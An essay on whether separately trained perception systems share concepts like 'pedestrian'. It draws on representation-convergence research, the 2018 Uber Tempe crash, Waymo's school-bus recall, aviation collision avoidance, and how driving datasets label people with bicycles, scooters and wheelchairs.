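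"Pedestrian" can also be recognized from part of an image for most people on foot, since a view of the legs or of the upper body is usually enough. The man with the bicycle presents a different problem. Any clear image shows that he is on foot and pushing a bicycle, so "on foot" and "on foot without a vehicle" are both redundant, because any function of redundant variables is also redundant. If A defines a pedestrian by the first and B by the second, each could compute the other's classification from its own internal state, but the two cars would still treat him differently. The theorem guarantees that a translation between the definitions exists, but it gives no reason to prefer either one.

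For "under 18", redundancy itself fails at the boundary. People's faces, voices and writing do not change on their eighteenth birthday, so they cannot be used to tell someone a month younger than 18 from someone a month older. The approximate theorem's guarantee can look good despite this, because it depends on average uncertainty. Suppose that the ages of a chatbot's users range evenly from 10 to 70, and that any sample of a user's writing reveals their age to within two years. Only one user in 15 is within two years of 18, so the average uncertainty is low. But as with Carol's nearly fair coins, almost all the uncertainty is about the cases near the boundary, which here include every 16- and 17-year-old.

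Whether separately trained systems arrive at the same concepts depends on what they observe. A passport and a school record each contain a date of birth, so either is enough to determine whether someone is under 18, but a chatbot usually has only the conversation.

Redundancy is likely to fail where a law or convention sets a cutoff on a continuous range, or makes a classification depend on a fact that most observations do not show, such as a birth date or a permit. If a legislature lowered an age limit from 18 to 16, people's appearance would not change. No amount of unlabelled data would reveal the new limit, so somebody would have to supply it through labels or a written definition.

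### Measuring whether networks converge

Researchers test whether real networks converge by comparing how they represent the same things. A network converts each input into a long list of numbers, its *representation*, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The axes of one network's space have no fixed relation to those of another's, so researchers give both networks the same items and compare how the points are arranged.

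| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Mutual nearest neighbours | The share of each item's k nearest neighbours in one network that are also among its k nearest in the other |
| Centred kernel alignment (CKA) | The full tables of similarities between pairs of items, from 0 for unrelated tables to 1 for tables that match up to scale |
| Representational similarity analysis (RSA) | The order of all the pairwise distances, from closest to furthest |
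| Spanning-tree overlap | The share of links in common when each network's points are joined into one tree of the shortest total length |

None of these measures involves deciding whether a concept applies to a given case. Two networks could arrange a thousand street scenes identically, and their vendors could still define "pedestrian" differently.

Huh, Cheung and colleagues started the current debate in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) by proposing that networks with different data and objectives are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". They compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more benchmark tasks were more alike in which images they represented as similar. They also compared vision models with language models on Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the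 captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the images.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives several reasons to expect separately trained systems to arrive at similar representations. The more tasks a system must perform, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them, and a larger network is more likely to be able to express the best one. The paper also notes that different sensors may capture different information, which limits this convergence. Touch, for example, conveys shape but not colour. The same limitation applies to cars with different sensors.

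Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that network size inflates some of the scores. Wider networks get a higher CKA even on unrelated data. Deeper networks have more layers, and researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so depth raises the score by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the pairs, so that captions no longer matched images, and recomputing the score many times. They took a threshold τ that shuffled pairs would exceed at most 5% of the time, and rescaled the real score s to

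(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

with negative values set to zero. Across 204 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the capability of the language model fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after this calibration. For nearest neighbours it stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argued that comparing nearest-neighbour overlap with CKA varies two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The researchers introduced spanning-tree overlap, which is global but ignores distances, and found that it also generally rose with model size. When they required distances to match as well, at a moderately strict setting, only 5.8% of the local score and 5.5% of the global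 score remained. A stricter test will always lower the score, but the upward trend with size also flattened. They argued that the important distinction is between which items are related and how far apart they are.

By October 2026, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, had cast doubt on both conclusions. About 88% of the tree links that two networks shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeated a local one. They also found that calibrating the best match among many layers can make the CKA trend disappear. In one family of language models, this procedure changed the correlation with model size from 0.68 to −0.85, though the family had only three sizes. When they calibrated at fixed layers, with the original preprocessing, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested. They regard global convergence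 as an open question.

### How fine the agreement is

A safety rule usually needs finer distinctions than "street scene" and "kitchen". *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models agree on finer distinctions by enlarging the collection of items. A vision model and a language model shared 13.5% of their ten nearest neighbours among 1,024 image–caption pairs, but 0.8% among 15 million. In a small collection, the models may share a neighbour because nothing closer is available. In a large one, the vision model's nearest neighbour might be a car in the same pose, while the language model's might be a caption about the same make of car. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the fixed number of neighbours, since the ten nearest items out of 15 million lie much closer than the ten nearest out of 1,024. Under either explanation, the models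 agreed only coarsely in the small collection.

The evidence for convergence is better when systems take the same kind of input, as competing vendors' products often do. In the larger collections, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still shared 35% to 62% of their neighbours, although one of these pairs was two sizes of the same model. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models ordered descriptions of photographs within a category almost identically, with an RSA between 0.94 and 0.98 across families. Two camera-based systems may therefore have much more in common than a camera-based system and a text-based one.

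Agreement is probably weakest for unusual cases. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that the representations of language models and text-embedding models are more alike for common words than for rare ones. Their results suggest that the noise in a word's representation is inversely proportional to the square root of the word's frequency, so a word 100 times rarer would have ten times the noise. If street scenes behave similarly, two cars' systems will have similar representations of people walking on pavements but different ones of someone pushing a cargo bike, where a shared definition would be most useful.

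Some of the convergence may also come from shared training data. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of four models reliably grouped concepts on related topics, but only one reliably grouped synonyms that looked different. According to the paper, this fits the statistics of shared text better than a deeper shared meaning, though the question remains open. Self-driving companies that record their own data, as TIER IV does, may have less in common than language-model developers who draw on the same web pages.

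### From a shared representation to a shared verdict

Even a close match between models' representations may not last through to the output. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, studied 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each network at the first layer from which a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

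The high early figure is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because much of the similarity may come from the networks' shared design. In a separate comparison, untrained models with random weights had an average CKA of 0.864, against 0.612 for trained models. These are also raw CKA scores, with the inflation that Gröger and colleagues described. The models may still have given the same answers despite the low later figure, since two networks can reach the same answer by different routes.

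A more direct test compared the similarity of models' representations with whether the models gave the same answer. In the middle layers, pairs of models had a higher CKA when their answers differed (0.951) than when they matched (0.906). The models were also more alike on problems that most of them failed than on those that most solved, except in mathematics. These were reasoning problems, and the result may apply less to a pedestrian detector, which does less processing between its internal representation and its output. Still, a vendor that wanted to show that its system agrees with a competitor's would need to compare their outputs.

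Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, object that similar structure does not determine what a representation is about. They draw on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's *disjunction problem*. Suppose a state in someone's brain occurs whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents "dog, or horse in poor light", so the person has not mistaken the horse for a dog.

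Driving software raises the same problem because it sometimes mistakes a pole for a person, as Autoware's developers found. If two vendors' networks responded identically to every person and every pole, all four similarity measures would give a perfect score. But no one could tell from that score whether both networks detect pedestrians and are wrong about poles, or detect upright objects of human size and are right about everything.

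One response, called *teleosemantics*, is that a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. Responding to the pole is then an error, because the state's function is to make the car stop for people. Early versions of the theory based function on evolution, which would exclude AI systems, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows functions to arise through learning and feedback. Landau and Keren infer that to know what a network represents, researchers must study how the rest of the system uses it. By that test, identical states in two cars could represent different things if the cars use them for different purposes.

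For a fixed set of test scenes, only the verdicts seem to matter, whatever the states are about. But somebody has to label the pole as a false alarm before the test can begin, and comparing the two networks will not supply that label. Landau and Keren dispute the claim that networks are converging on the structure of reality. They accept that the evidence is compatible with the weaker claim that networks trained on large datasets develop similar useful structures.

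If that weaker claim holds for two vendors' perception systems, a standard would be easier to write and to test. If a few hundred reference cases fixed a boundary in A's system, the same cases would be more likely to fix it in the same place in B's. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that agents who want to communicate should look for natural latents and attach their words to them. A standard could likewise rely on position, size and speed wherever these are enough. Vendors would still need to agree on whether the man with the bicycle is a pedestrian, at what age childhood ends, and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. They would also need to repeat their comparisons, because nobody would have committed to maintaining the convergence and a new sensor or dataset could undo it.

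## What goes wrong when systems disagree about the same state

Two vendors can classify the man with the bicycle differently for years without hurting anyone, as long as he never encounters a car that classifies him wrongly. Such differences might cause harm in four ways. A car may mishandle someone who does not fit its classes, or two systems may act on incompatible interpretations of the same scene. Regulators may be unable to tell which vendor is safer, and a vendor may profit by choosing the narrower definition. The evidence for these harms ranges from a full federal crash investigation to little more than an argument.

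### A person who does not fit the classes

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo fitted with experimental driving software from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a lit road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's data to reconstruct how the software classified her.

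The software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", and it predicted the object's movement based on that label. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane, and it treated "other" objects as static. It assigned pedestrians an explicit goal only when they were near a crosswalk, though it might predict a crossing elsewhere from their speed if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. Whenever an object's label changed, the software stopped using its record of the object's past positions.

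| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between that lane and static |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
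| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman's successive positions would have shown that she was crossing the road, but the software discarded them each time it changed her label. None of the labels led it to predict that she would walk across the lanes. It detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but did not identify an emergency until 1.2 seconds before.

Even then the software did not brake, because its developers had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking. They worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, the software could not avoid the collision within its braking limit of 7 m/s², and it was not designed to brake hard merely to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h) when it hit her.

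A rough calculation shows that the car could have stopped in time had it not lost those seconds. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 metres away and moving at 20 metres per second. Stopping in that distance takes a constant deceleration of v²/2d, which is 400/148, or about 2.7 m/s², well under half of the software's limit.

The Safety Board named the human operator, not the labels, as the probable cause. She was watching her phone and would otherwise probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The Board also found that the company had failed to manage the risk from its software's limitations, including the software's inability to classify the pedestrian and predict her path.

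An advocate of common definitions also has to explain why this case supports their use, since it involved only one vendor. Uber's engineers repaired the software without needing an agreement with a competitor. They made it keep an object's history when the label changed, made it treat crossing away from a crosswalk as a possible goal, and removed the braking delay. In the company's simulation of the crash, the new software recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

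A shared set of reference cases would probably have exposed the gap in Uber's software earlier. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks while the software was driving, so a test with someone wheeling a bicycle across a road at night would have been an obvious case to include. This supports shared tests more than shared wording, because the software could have had a perfect written definition of "pedestrian" and still given the woman three other labels.

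A recall by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, involved a similar-looking failure with a different recorded cause. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, covers cars that stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, then set off again too early. A software release in August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, a car could conclude that it was impeding the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to get out of the way. The car was already yielding to the bus, so the fault lay in prediction and in the ranking of two rules.

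Perception problems may have caused some of the other school-bus incidents. According to *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin*, Waymo said that a car in an earlier incident could not see the bus's lights or stop sign. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix. NHTSA opened a further inquiry in November 2026 to find out why.

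### Two views of one scene

Systems often share conclusions without the evidence behind them. One system might send "path clear" to mean that it has detected no pedestrians, while the receiving system might treat it as meaning that nothing is in the way. Both could work as their makers intended, and the car could still hit a man with a bicycle because the first system didn't classify him as a pedestrian.

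NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. It then sent a human assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

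The Safety Board has not said why the assistant gave the wrong answer. The assistant may have misread the images, or understood "active signals" differently from the people who wrote the prompt. The incident shows that a wrong answer can undo a correct stop, but it does not prove that the definitions differed. A month earlier, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) had asked Waymo which criteria the car and its remote assistants use to decide whether the car may pass a stopped bus.

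The car in Tempe also had two systems that could have commanded the brakes. Volvo's built-in emergency braking could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's walk with its own system active, assuming its sensors worked ideally. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and worked out when each system should have priority, so the two could run together.

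Aviation has gone much further in making separate systems act together. Most airliners carry a device called TCAS II, short for Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which questions the transponders (automatic radio responders) of nearby aircraft. From the replies it calculates *tau*, an estimate of the time until the two aircraft are closest:

τ = range / closing speed

The Flight Safety Foundation gives the system's design limits as a closing speed of 1,200 knots and reliable tracking out to 14 nautical miles. An aircraft at both limits has a tau of 14/1,200 of an hour, or 42 seconds. Time is a better measure of threat than distance because two aircraft five nautical miles apart have only 20 seconds if they are closing at 900 knots, but five minutes if one is overtaking the other with a closing speed of 60 knots.

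Rival manufacturers of TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, implement the same definition of a threat. Bendix-King and Honeywell both built early units to one published performance standard, according to a booklet from the FAA, the US aviation regulator. The FAA had earlier rejected several manufacturers' incompatible designs because they would have raised too many unnecessary alarms in busy airspace and would have protected an aircraft only against others with the same equipment. When two aircraft with TCAS II approach each other, their units exchange messages to coordinate manoeuvres, so that one crew is instructed to climb and the other to descend. Safety studies estimated that the system leaves fewer than a tenth of the near-collisions that would happen without it, though it also causes a few.

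On 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev 154 passenger aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. According to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*, both aircraft had the most advanced version of the TCAS collision-avoidance system then available. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the German accident investigation bureau (BFU), shows that the shared definition worked. The Boeing's unit issued a traffic warning 50 seconds before the collision and an instruction to descend 36 seconds before. The Tupolev's unit issued an instruction to climb. But an air traffic controller who had noticed the conflict too late had told the Tupolev's crew to descend, and they obeyed the controller, so both aircraft descended. The BFU's timeline shows that the Tupolev's unit was still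 calling for a faster climb eight seconds before the collision.

The two machines identified the same threat and gave compatible instructions for escaping it, but there was no equally clear agreement on whether pilots should follow the machine or the controller. The investigators found the rules on this, from international bodies down to the manufacturer and the airlines, "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The crews therefore needed more than a common definition. The collision also influenced the standard for the machines. A version published in 2008 lets them reverse their commands in more of the situations where two aircraft are climbing or descending together, which helps when one crew does the opposite of what its machine advises.

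Systems that share a calculation also share its mistakes. The plain ratio gives too little warning when aircraft drift together slowly, so TCAS uses a modified tau that allows for distance. Kuchar (2006) traced a set of near-collisions in simulations at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to this modified tau, which could be much smaller than the actual tau when aircraft were on nearly parallel tracks. Every unit that follows the standard would have the same weakness. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which several systems fail at once from a shared cause.

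One good reason to doubt that the comparison with aviation carries over to cars is that pedestrians have no transponders. TCAS gets an identity and usually an altitude from the other aircraft, and offers no protection against one without a working transponder. A car has to detect a person from raw sensor data. Vendors could still share the calculations that follow detection, such as how many seconds away an object must be before the car brakes, but they could not borrow a way of deciding who counts as a pedestrian from aviation.

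Competing vendors' cars mostly do not coordinate with each other. If one stops for a pedestrian and another does not, neither is relying on the other's classification. For now, incompatible views are most dangerous within a single vehicle, between its driving software, its built-in safety systems and the people who supervise it. These can come from different companies, as they did when Uber installed its driving software in Volvo cars that had their own safety systems.

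### Safety records that nobody can compare

When vendors' systems disagree about a predicate, the public can tell from the vendors' safety records whose definition works better only if those records count the same things.

California has long asked companies that test self-driving cars to report disengagements. Its 2018 testing rules defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode because the technology failed or because safe operation required the test driver to take immediate control. The company has to judge whether a takeover was necessary for safety. Suppose companies A and B each drive 100,000 miles, and each company's test drivers take over 50 times. A reports all 50 takeovers. B replays each one in simulation, decides the car would have driven safely without the takeover in 45 cases, and reports the other five. The public record would show one disengagement per 2,000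 miles for A and one per 20,000 for B, even if the two companies' cars drove identically.

NHTSA's Standing General Order, the federal crash-reporting rule, avoids some of this disagreement by starting from a physical event. As amended in June 2025, it covers crashes in which an automated driving system was active within the previous 30 seconds and that met a harm threshold, such as an injury or more than $1,000 of property damage. People can agree on whether a car hit something more easily than on whether a takeover was necessary, but the rule can miss a car that behaves dangerously for a long time without hitting anything.

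Two federal investigations of the same Waymo software began from different sources. A report filed under the order prompted the investigation described in NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The school-bus investigation began three months earlier with a news story. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists one incident and no crashes, but it describes earlier similar incidents as likely because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week. A regulator who looked only at crash reports would have missed the problem.

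The numbers that people then produced were hard to reconcile:

| Who counted | What they counted | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Austin's school district | Incidents of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses | 19 |
| Atlanta's public schools | Violations by Waymo cars near school buses | 6 |
| Waymo, in its recall report | Citations linked to the recalled behaviour, September to November 2025 | 12 |
| Waymo, in November 2026 | School-bus citations since March 2026 | 0 |

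All four figures could be correct. Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, passed Austin's figure on to Waymo for NHTSA. That figure covers one city, and at least five of its incidents came after Waymo's software update, whereas the last of Waymo's 12 citations dates from just before the update was complete. Some incidents also lead to no citation, including the first event that Waymo linked to the fault, on 22 September 2025. The last figure, which St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, counts how often the authorities cited the company, not how often its cars passed a bus.

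NHTSA's definition is broader than the one in the recall. The recall covers cars that yield to a bus and then move too soon. The agency's request covers any car that passes a bus while the bus is preparing to load or unload, loading or unloading, or just finishing, or while its stop arm is out. A car that passed without ever slowing down would count under the agency's definition but not under the recall's.

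A fair comparison also needs a rate, and the agency asked how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. If the company answers from its cars' own logs, the answer depends on the classifier under investigation. Suppose a car encounters 100 stopped buses, fails to recognise 10 and drives past them. Its log would show 90 encounters and no violations. Another vendor's car that recognised all 100 and wrongly passed two would look worse.

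One way around the problem is to compare injuries, which hospitals and police can record without using any classifier. Waymo's chief safety officer did this when announcing the recall, saying that the company's cars have 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (quoted in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). Injuries are probably a better measure of a large fleet's overall safety than disengagements or citations. But they are rare enough that a small vendor may go years without a meaningful figure, and they would reveal a fault around school buses only after a car had hit someone.

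Regulators can also ask for the recordings and apply one definition to all of them. NHTSA requested video of every school-bus incident, whether or not it was reportable under the crash order. With the video, the agency doesn't have to rely on the vendor's labels, at least for incidents that somebody has noticed. But getting it took a formal investigation of a single company, and the agency would have to investigate others the same way before it could rank them.

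### Profiting from the narrower definition

A vendor might also prefer a narrow definition because it makes the product more attractive. Suppose B excludes people with bicycles from its pedestrian class and A includes them. B's car stops less often, its passengers arrive sooner, and its test drivers have fewer unnecessary stops to override. Customers notice the smoother ride but never see the list of classes. A then loses business for being careful, which gives it a reason to narrow its own definition.

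Each step is plausible, but the evidence that vendors behave this way is weak. Neither the investigation of the Tempe crash nor the published record of the school-bus inquiry identifies a company that narrowed a class to gain an advantage. The closest thing in Tempe is the one-second braking delay, where developers accepted slower reactions to real hazards in order to have fewer false alarms. But that was a choice about when to act, and it had a safety rationale. Uber later reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, where the problem may be smaller than at the 45 mph it had allowed before.

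Waymo's public statements are better evidence that it measures selectively than that it defines states selectively. When asked about passing school buses, it pointed to injury crashes and later to its lack of citations. Companies commonly answer criticism with their best figures, which does not show that the software's classes were chosen for the same reason. The recall's description may be narrow simply because a recall has to identify a particular defect and its remedy. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes the company as saying that it had collected data on buses' light patterns with the school district, which suggests an effort to recognise more cases.

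A defender of the industry could add that narrow definitions are bad for business. After the Tempe crash, Uber closed its operation there and stopped testing on public roads for nine months. It resumed only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. Any vendor aware of this has a strong motive to detect more people.

That deterrent depends on somebody noticing the harm and tracing it to the vendor. It is strong when a car kills a pedestrian and investigators obtain its data. It is much weaker when a car passes too close to people with bicycles, since nobody has to report that and each person sees only one incident. The vendors' labelling rules, with dates and reasons for each change, would be better evidence. An auditor could then check whether the definition of a pedestrian narrowed as a launch approached or after customers complained about sudden stops, and whether the people it left out were harder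 to detect or only inconvenient to stop for.

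## Road vehicles: classes of object and the interfaces that carry them

Few vendors publish the labelling rules they use for the cars they sell. The nearest public substitutes are research datasets from companies and universities, which come with object classes and instructions for annotators. These instructions often settle cases that a rule such as "yield to pedestrians" leaves open. Industry standards mainly cover a later step, when one component or vehicle passes its classifications to another.

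### Five datasets, three road users

The five datasets below are among the best known in driving research. Companies that develop self-driving cars released nuScenes and Waymo Open, and the other three come largely from academic research.

| Dataset | Man pushing a bicycle | Rider of an electric kick scooter | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | Pedestrian, with a separate box for the bicycle | "Personal mobility", a kind of pedestrian | "Wheelchair", a kind of pedestrian |
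| Waymo Open | Pedestrian, in a box that leaves out the bicycle | Pedestrian, in a box that includes the scooter | No specific rule |
| SemanticKITTI | Bicyclist | No specific rule | No specific rule |
| KITTI | Probably pedestrian | No specific class | Pedestrian or "person sitting" |
| Cityscapes | Person | Rider | Rider |

The KITTI row is the least certain because it rests on the class names and on *Step 4*, a tutorial by the software company Voxel51. The tutorial explains "pedestrian" as a person standing or walking and "cyclist" as a person on a bicycle.

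Cityscapes has the neatest test. The labeller imagines that the human moves one metre and stops again, and chooses "person" if the human would walk that metre. The rule explicitly counts people who push a bicycle, or stand beside one without straddling it, as persons. This settles one of the earlier awkward cases, because the man is no longer labelled "person" when he stops astride the frame at the kerb.

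SemanticKITTI classifies the man pushing his bicycle the opposite way, although its definitions started largely from those of Cityscapes. The dataset's creators labelled individual laser points, and a single scan has too few points to separate a rider from a bicycle, so they put both into one class, "bicyclist". They extended this class to humans standing within arm's reach of a bicycle, which would include someone waiting for a bus beside a parked one. A network trained on both datasets without correction would receive contradictory labels for the same man.

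The datasets split differently over how to label scooter riders. From a distance, scooter riders look like pedestrians, but they can travel as fast as cyclists. In nuScenes, moving pedestrians average 1.3 metres per second and moving bicycles 4. Software that assumed these averages would expect a "pedestrian" to cover about 4 metres in three seconds and a "bicycle" 12. Good tracking reduces the problem because it lets a car measure the scooter's actual speed, so the label matters most just after detection, before the car has a reliable track.

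Under Waymo's rules, a definition can also depend on what the labeller can see. *CorrMem* (2026) reproduces the rules, which exclude mannequins, statues, posters and reflections. Labellers leave an object unlabelled if they cannot tell from the camera image whether it is a pedestrian. This keeps guesses out of the data, but a test on the dataset cannot measure performance on people the labellers could not identify, who could include people in dark clothing at night.

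*CorrMem* tested how well an AI system can follow such rules by giving the Waymo rules to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and having it outline the pedestrians in street images. The first attempts scored 73.8 out of 100 for overlap. Adding a cycle of checking and correction, and a memory of corrections from earlier images, raised the score to 83.5. With the newer Gemini 3 Flash, the two scores were only slightly higher, at 75.8 and 84.1. Some of the errors must be badly drawn outlines, so the scores do not isolate misunderstanding of the rules. Still, the improvement suggests that worked corrections add something to the written rules, much as reference cases would.

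Such corrections can also change a definition. One in *CorrMem* excludes a person "seated on a bicycle with their feet on pedals" if the bicycle appears to be moving. Neither Waymo's nor Cityscapes' rules require a cyclist's bicycle to be moving. A system that relied on the correction alone might count a cyclist waiting at a red light with one foot on the ground as a pedestrian.

### How a benchmark lost its wheelchair users

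The full nuScenes dataset has 23 classes, but its detection challenge, in which research teams compete to find objects, uses only 10. According to *nuScenes*, the organisers merged similar classes and removed those with fewer than 10,000 annotations. The *data card nuScenes* gives the counts for the rarer kinds of pedestrian:

| Class in the full dataset | Annotations | Treatment in the detection challenge |
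|---|---|---|
| Child | 2,066 | Merged into "pedestrian" |
| Stroller | 1,072 | Removed |
| Police officer | 727 | Merged into "pedestrian" |
| Wheelchair | 503 | Removed |
| Personal mobility | 395 | Removed |

All five classes fall far below 10,000, so the count alone does not explain which ones stayed. Children and police officers stayed because the organisers considered them similar enough to other pedestrians to merge. The organisers could also have merged wheelchair users, whom the full dataset already lists under "human.pedestrian". They may have chosen not to because a person in a wheelchair has a different outline from someone walking, which could make the merged class harder to learn.

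The removal affects both training and scoring. A network trained only on the challenge's classes learns to treat a wheelchair user as background. If it still detects her as a pedestrian, the detection matches no label and the scoring counts it as a false alarm. In a similar case, KITTI's scoring of pedestrian detectors ignores detections of seated people instead of counting them as errors.

Wheelchairs make up 0.04% of the annotations in nuScenes, so a team's average score would barely change however well its method detected them. This could happen without anyone deciding that cars should ignore wheelchair users. The organisers were designing a competition, and a vendor can train its own network on all 23 classes or on different data. But researchers choose between methods partly by their scores on such challenges, and these scores give them no reason to prefer a method that detects wheelchair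 users well.

*InfraParis* (2023), a dataset recorded around Paris, also has no bounding boxes for wheelchair users, but for a different reason. Its labelling rules closely follow those of Cityscapes and class wheelchair users as riders, along with people on horses and in open-top cars, but its object-detection annotations cover only the class "person".

Which objects are counted in a test can matter as much as what they are called. PointPillars, a lidar detector that the nuScenes team used as a baseline, had an average precision of about 1% for bicycles. Average precision combines how many objects a detector finds with how often its detections are right. With the same network and labels, the figure rose to 30% when the team counted only bicycles on roads and pavements. The team attributes the difference to bicycles elsewhere, which tend to be parked and partly hidden. Two vendors with identical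 definitions could publish figures this far apart just because they tested in different places.

### The dataset and the car on the street

A company's public dataset is weak evidence of which object classes its cars use. Waymo's *Perception* describes several sets of classes for one collection of recordings. The boxes in the lidar data have four classes: vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and signs. A more detailed labelling of the lidar points has 23 categories, and a similar labelling of the camera images has 28, including "motorcyclist" and "pedestrian object". Waymo's cars might use any of these sets, or something else.

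Waymo's *FAQ* warns against using the dataset to judge how a real vehicle performs, because the recordings mix manual and autonomous driving without showing which is which. The warning concerns driving behaviour, but inferring the object classes used in Waymo's robotaxis from those in the dataset would be equally uncertain.

The licence also limits how far Waymo's definitions can spread through its data. Waymo's examples of unacceptable use include an engineer at another self-driving company training a prototype detector on the dataset and running it on a vehicle at a test track. The company also doesn't allow anyone to put a model trained on the dataset into a product for customers. A competitor can apply Waymo's rule about people pushing bicycles to its own recordings, but it may not build its product from the labelled examples that show how Waymo's labellers applied the rule.

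Labelling firms are another possible route to common definitions, because one firm can work for several competing vendors. Scale AI labelled nuScenes for the car-technology company Aptiv, and says its work included deciding on the taxonomy and developing the labellers' instructions. But the firm has used more than one scheme. In Scale AI's *Private Docs Introduction*, someone pushing a bicycle is a "pedestrian with object", a class that also covers people in wheelchairs, while people on skateboards, roller skates, Segways and non-motorised scooters are "wheeled pedestrians". Vendors that use the same labelling firm can still end up with different definitions if the firm lets each customer choose its classes.

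### Translating between sets of classes

ASAM, a standards association whose members include carmakers and their suppliers, holds that several taxonomies can coexist as long as the mappings between them are clear. Competitors would then not have to agree on a single taxonomy. Whether a mapping is possible depends on how the classes overlap.

Let f(x) be the label that one dataset gives to a road user x, and g(x) the label that another gives. A translation is a function t that turns the first label into the second:

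t(f(x)) = g(x) for every x

Such a function exists exactly when any two road users with the same label under f also have the same label under g. If f gives the same label to two people whom g distinguishes, the distinction cannot be recovered from that label.

| Dataset | On foot | Pushing a bicycle | Riding a bicycle | Riding a scooter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo Open | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Pedestrian |
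| Cityscapes | Person | Person | Rider | Rider |
| SemanticKITTI | Person | Bicyclist | Bicyclist | No specific rule |

All six possible translations between these three datasets fail, because each dataset has a class that combines people whom each of the others separates. Waymo's "pedestrian" includes people on foot and people on scooters, whom Cityscapes separates. The Cityscapes "rider" includes cyclists and scooter riders, whom Waymo separates. SemanticKITTI's "bicyclist" includes people pushing bicycles and people riding them, whom both other datasets separate.

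Other information in a recording can sometimes make a translation possible. Cityscapes labels bicycles as well as riders, so a program could look for a bicycle underneath the rider. Recording finer classes from the start is more dependable. A scheme with a class for each of the four columns would translate into all three datasets, and each vendor could then combine the classes as it chose. However, finer classes have fewer examples, which is why wheelchair users are missing from the nuScenes challenge.

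ASAM's OpenLABEL, a standard file format for annotations, suits this approach because it specifies how to write an annotation but lets each project supply its own list of classes. ASAM says an annotation can cover objects, areas, and relations between objects, such as the relation between a pedestrian and a bicycle. A labeller could therefore mark the man and the bicycle separately and record that he is pushing it. A vendor could still treat him as a cyclist later.

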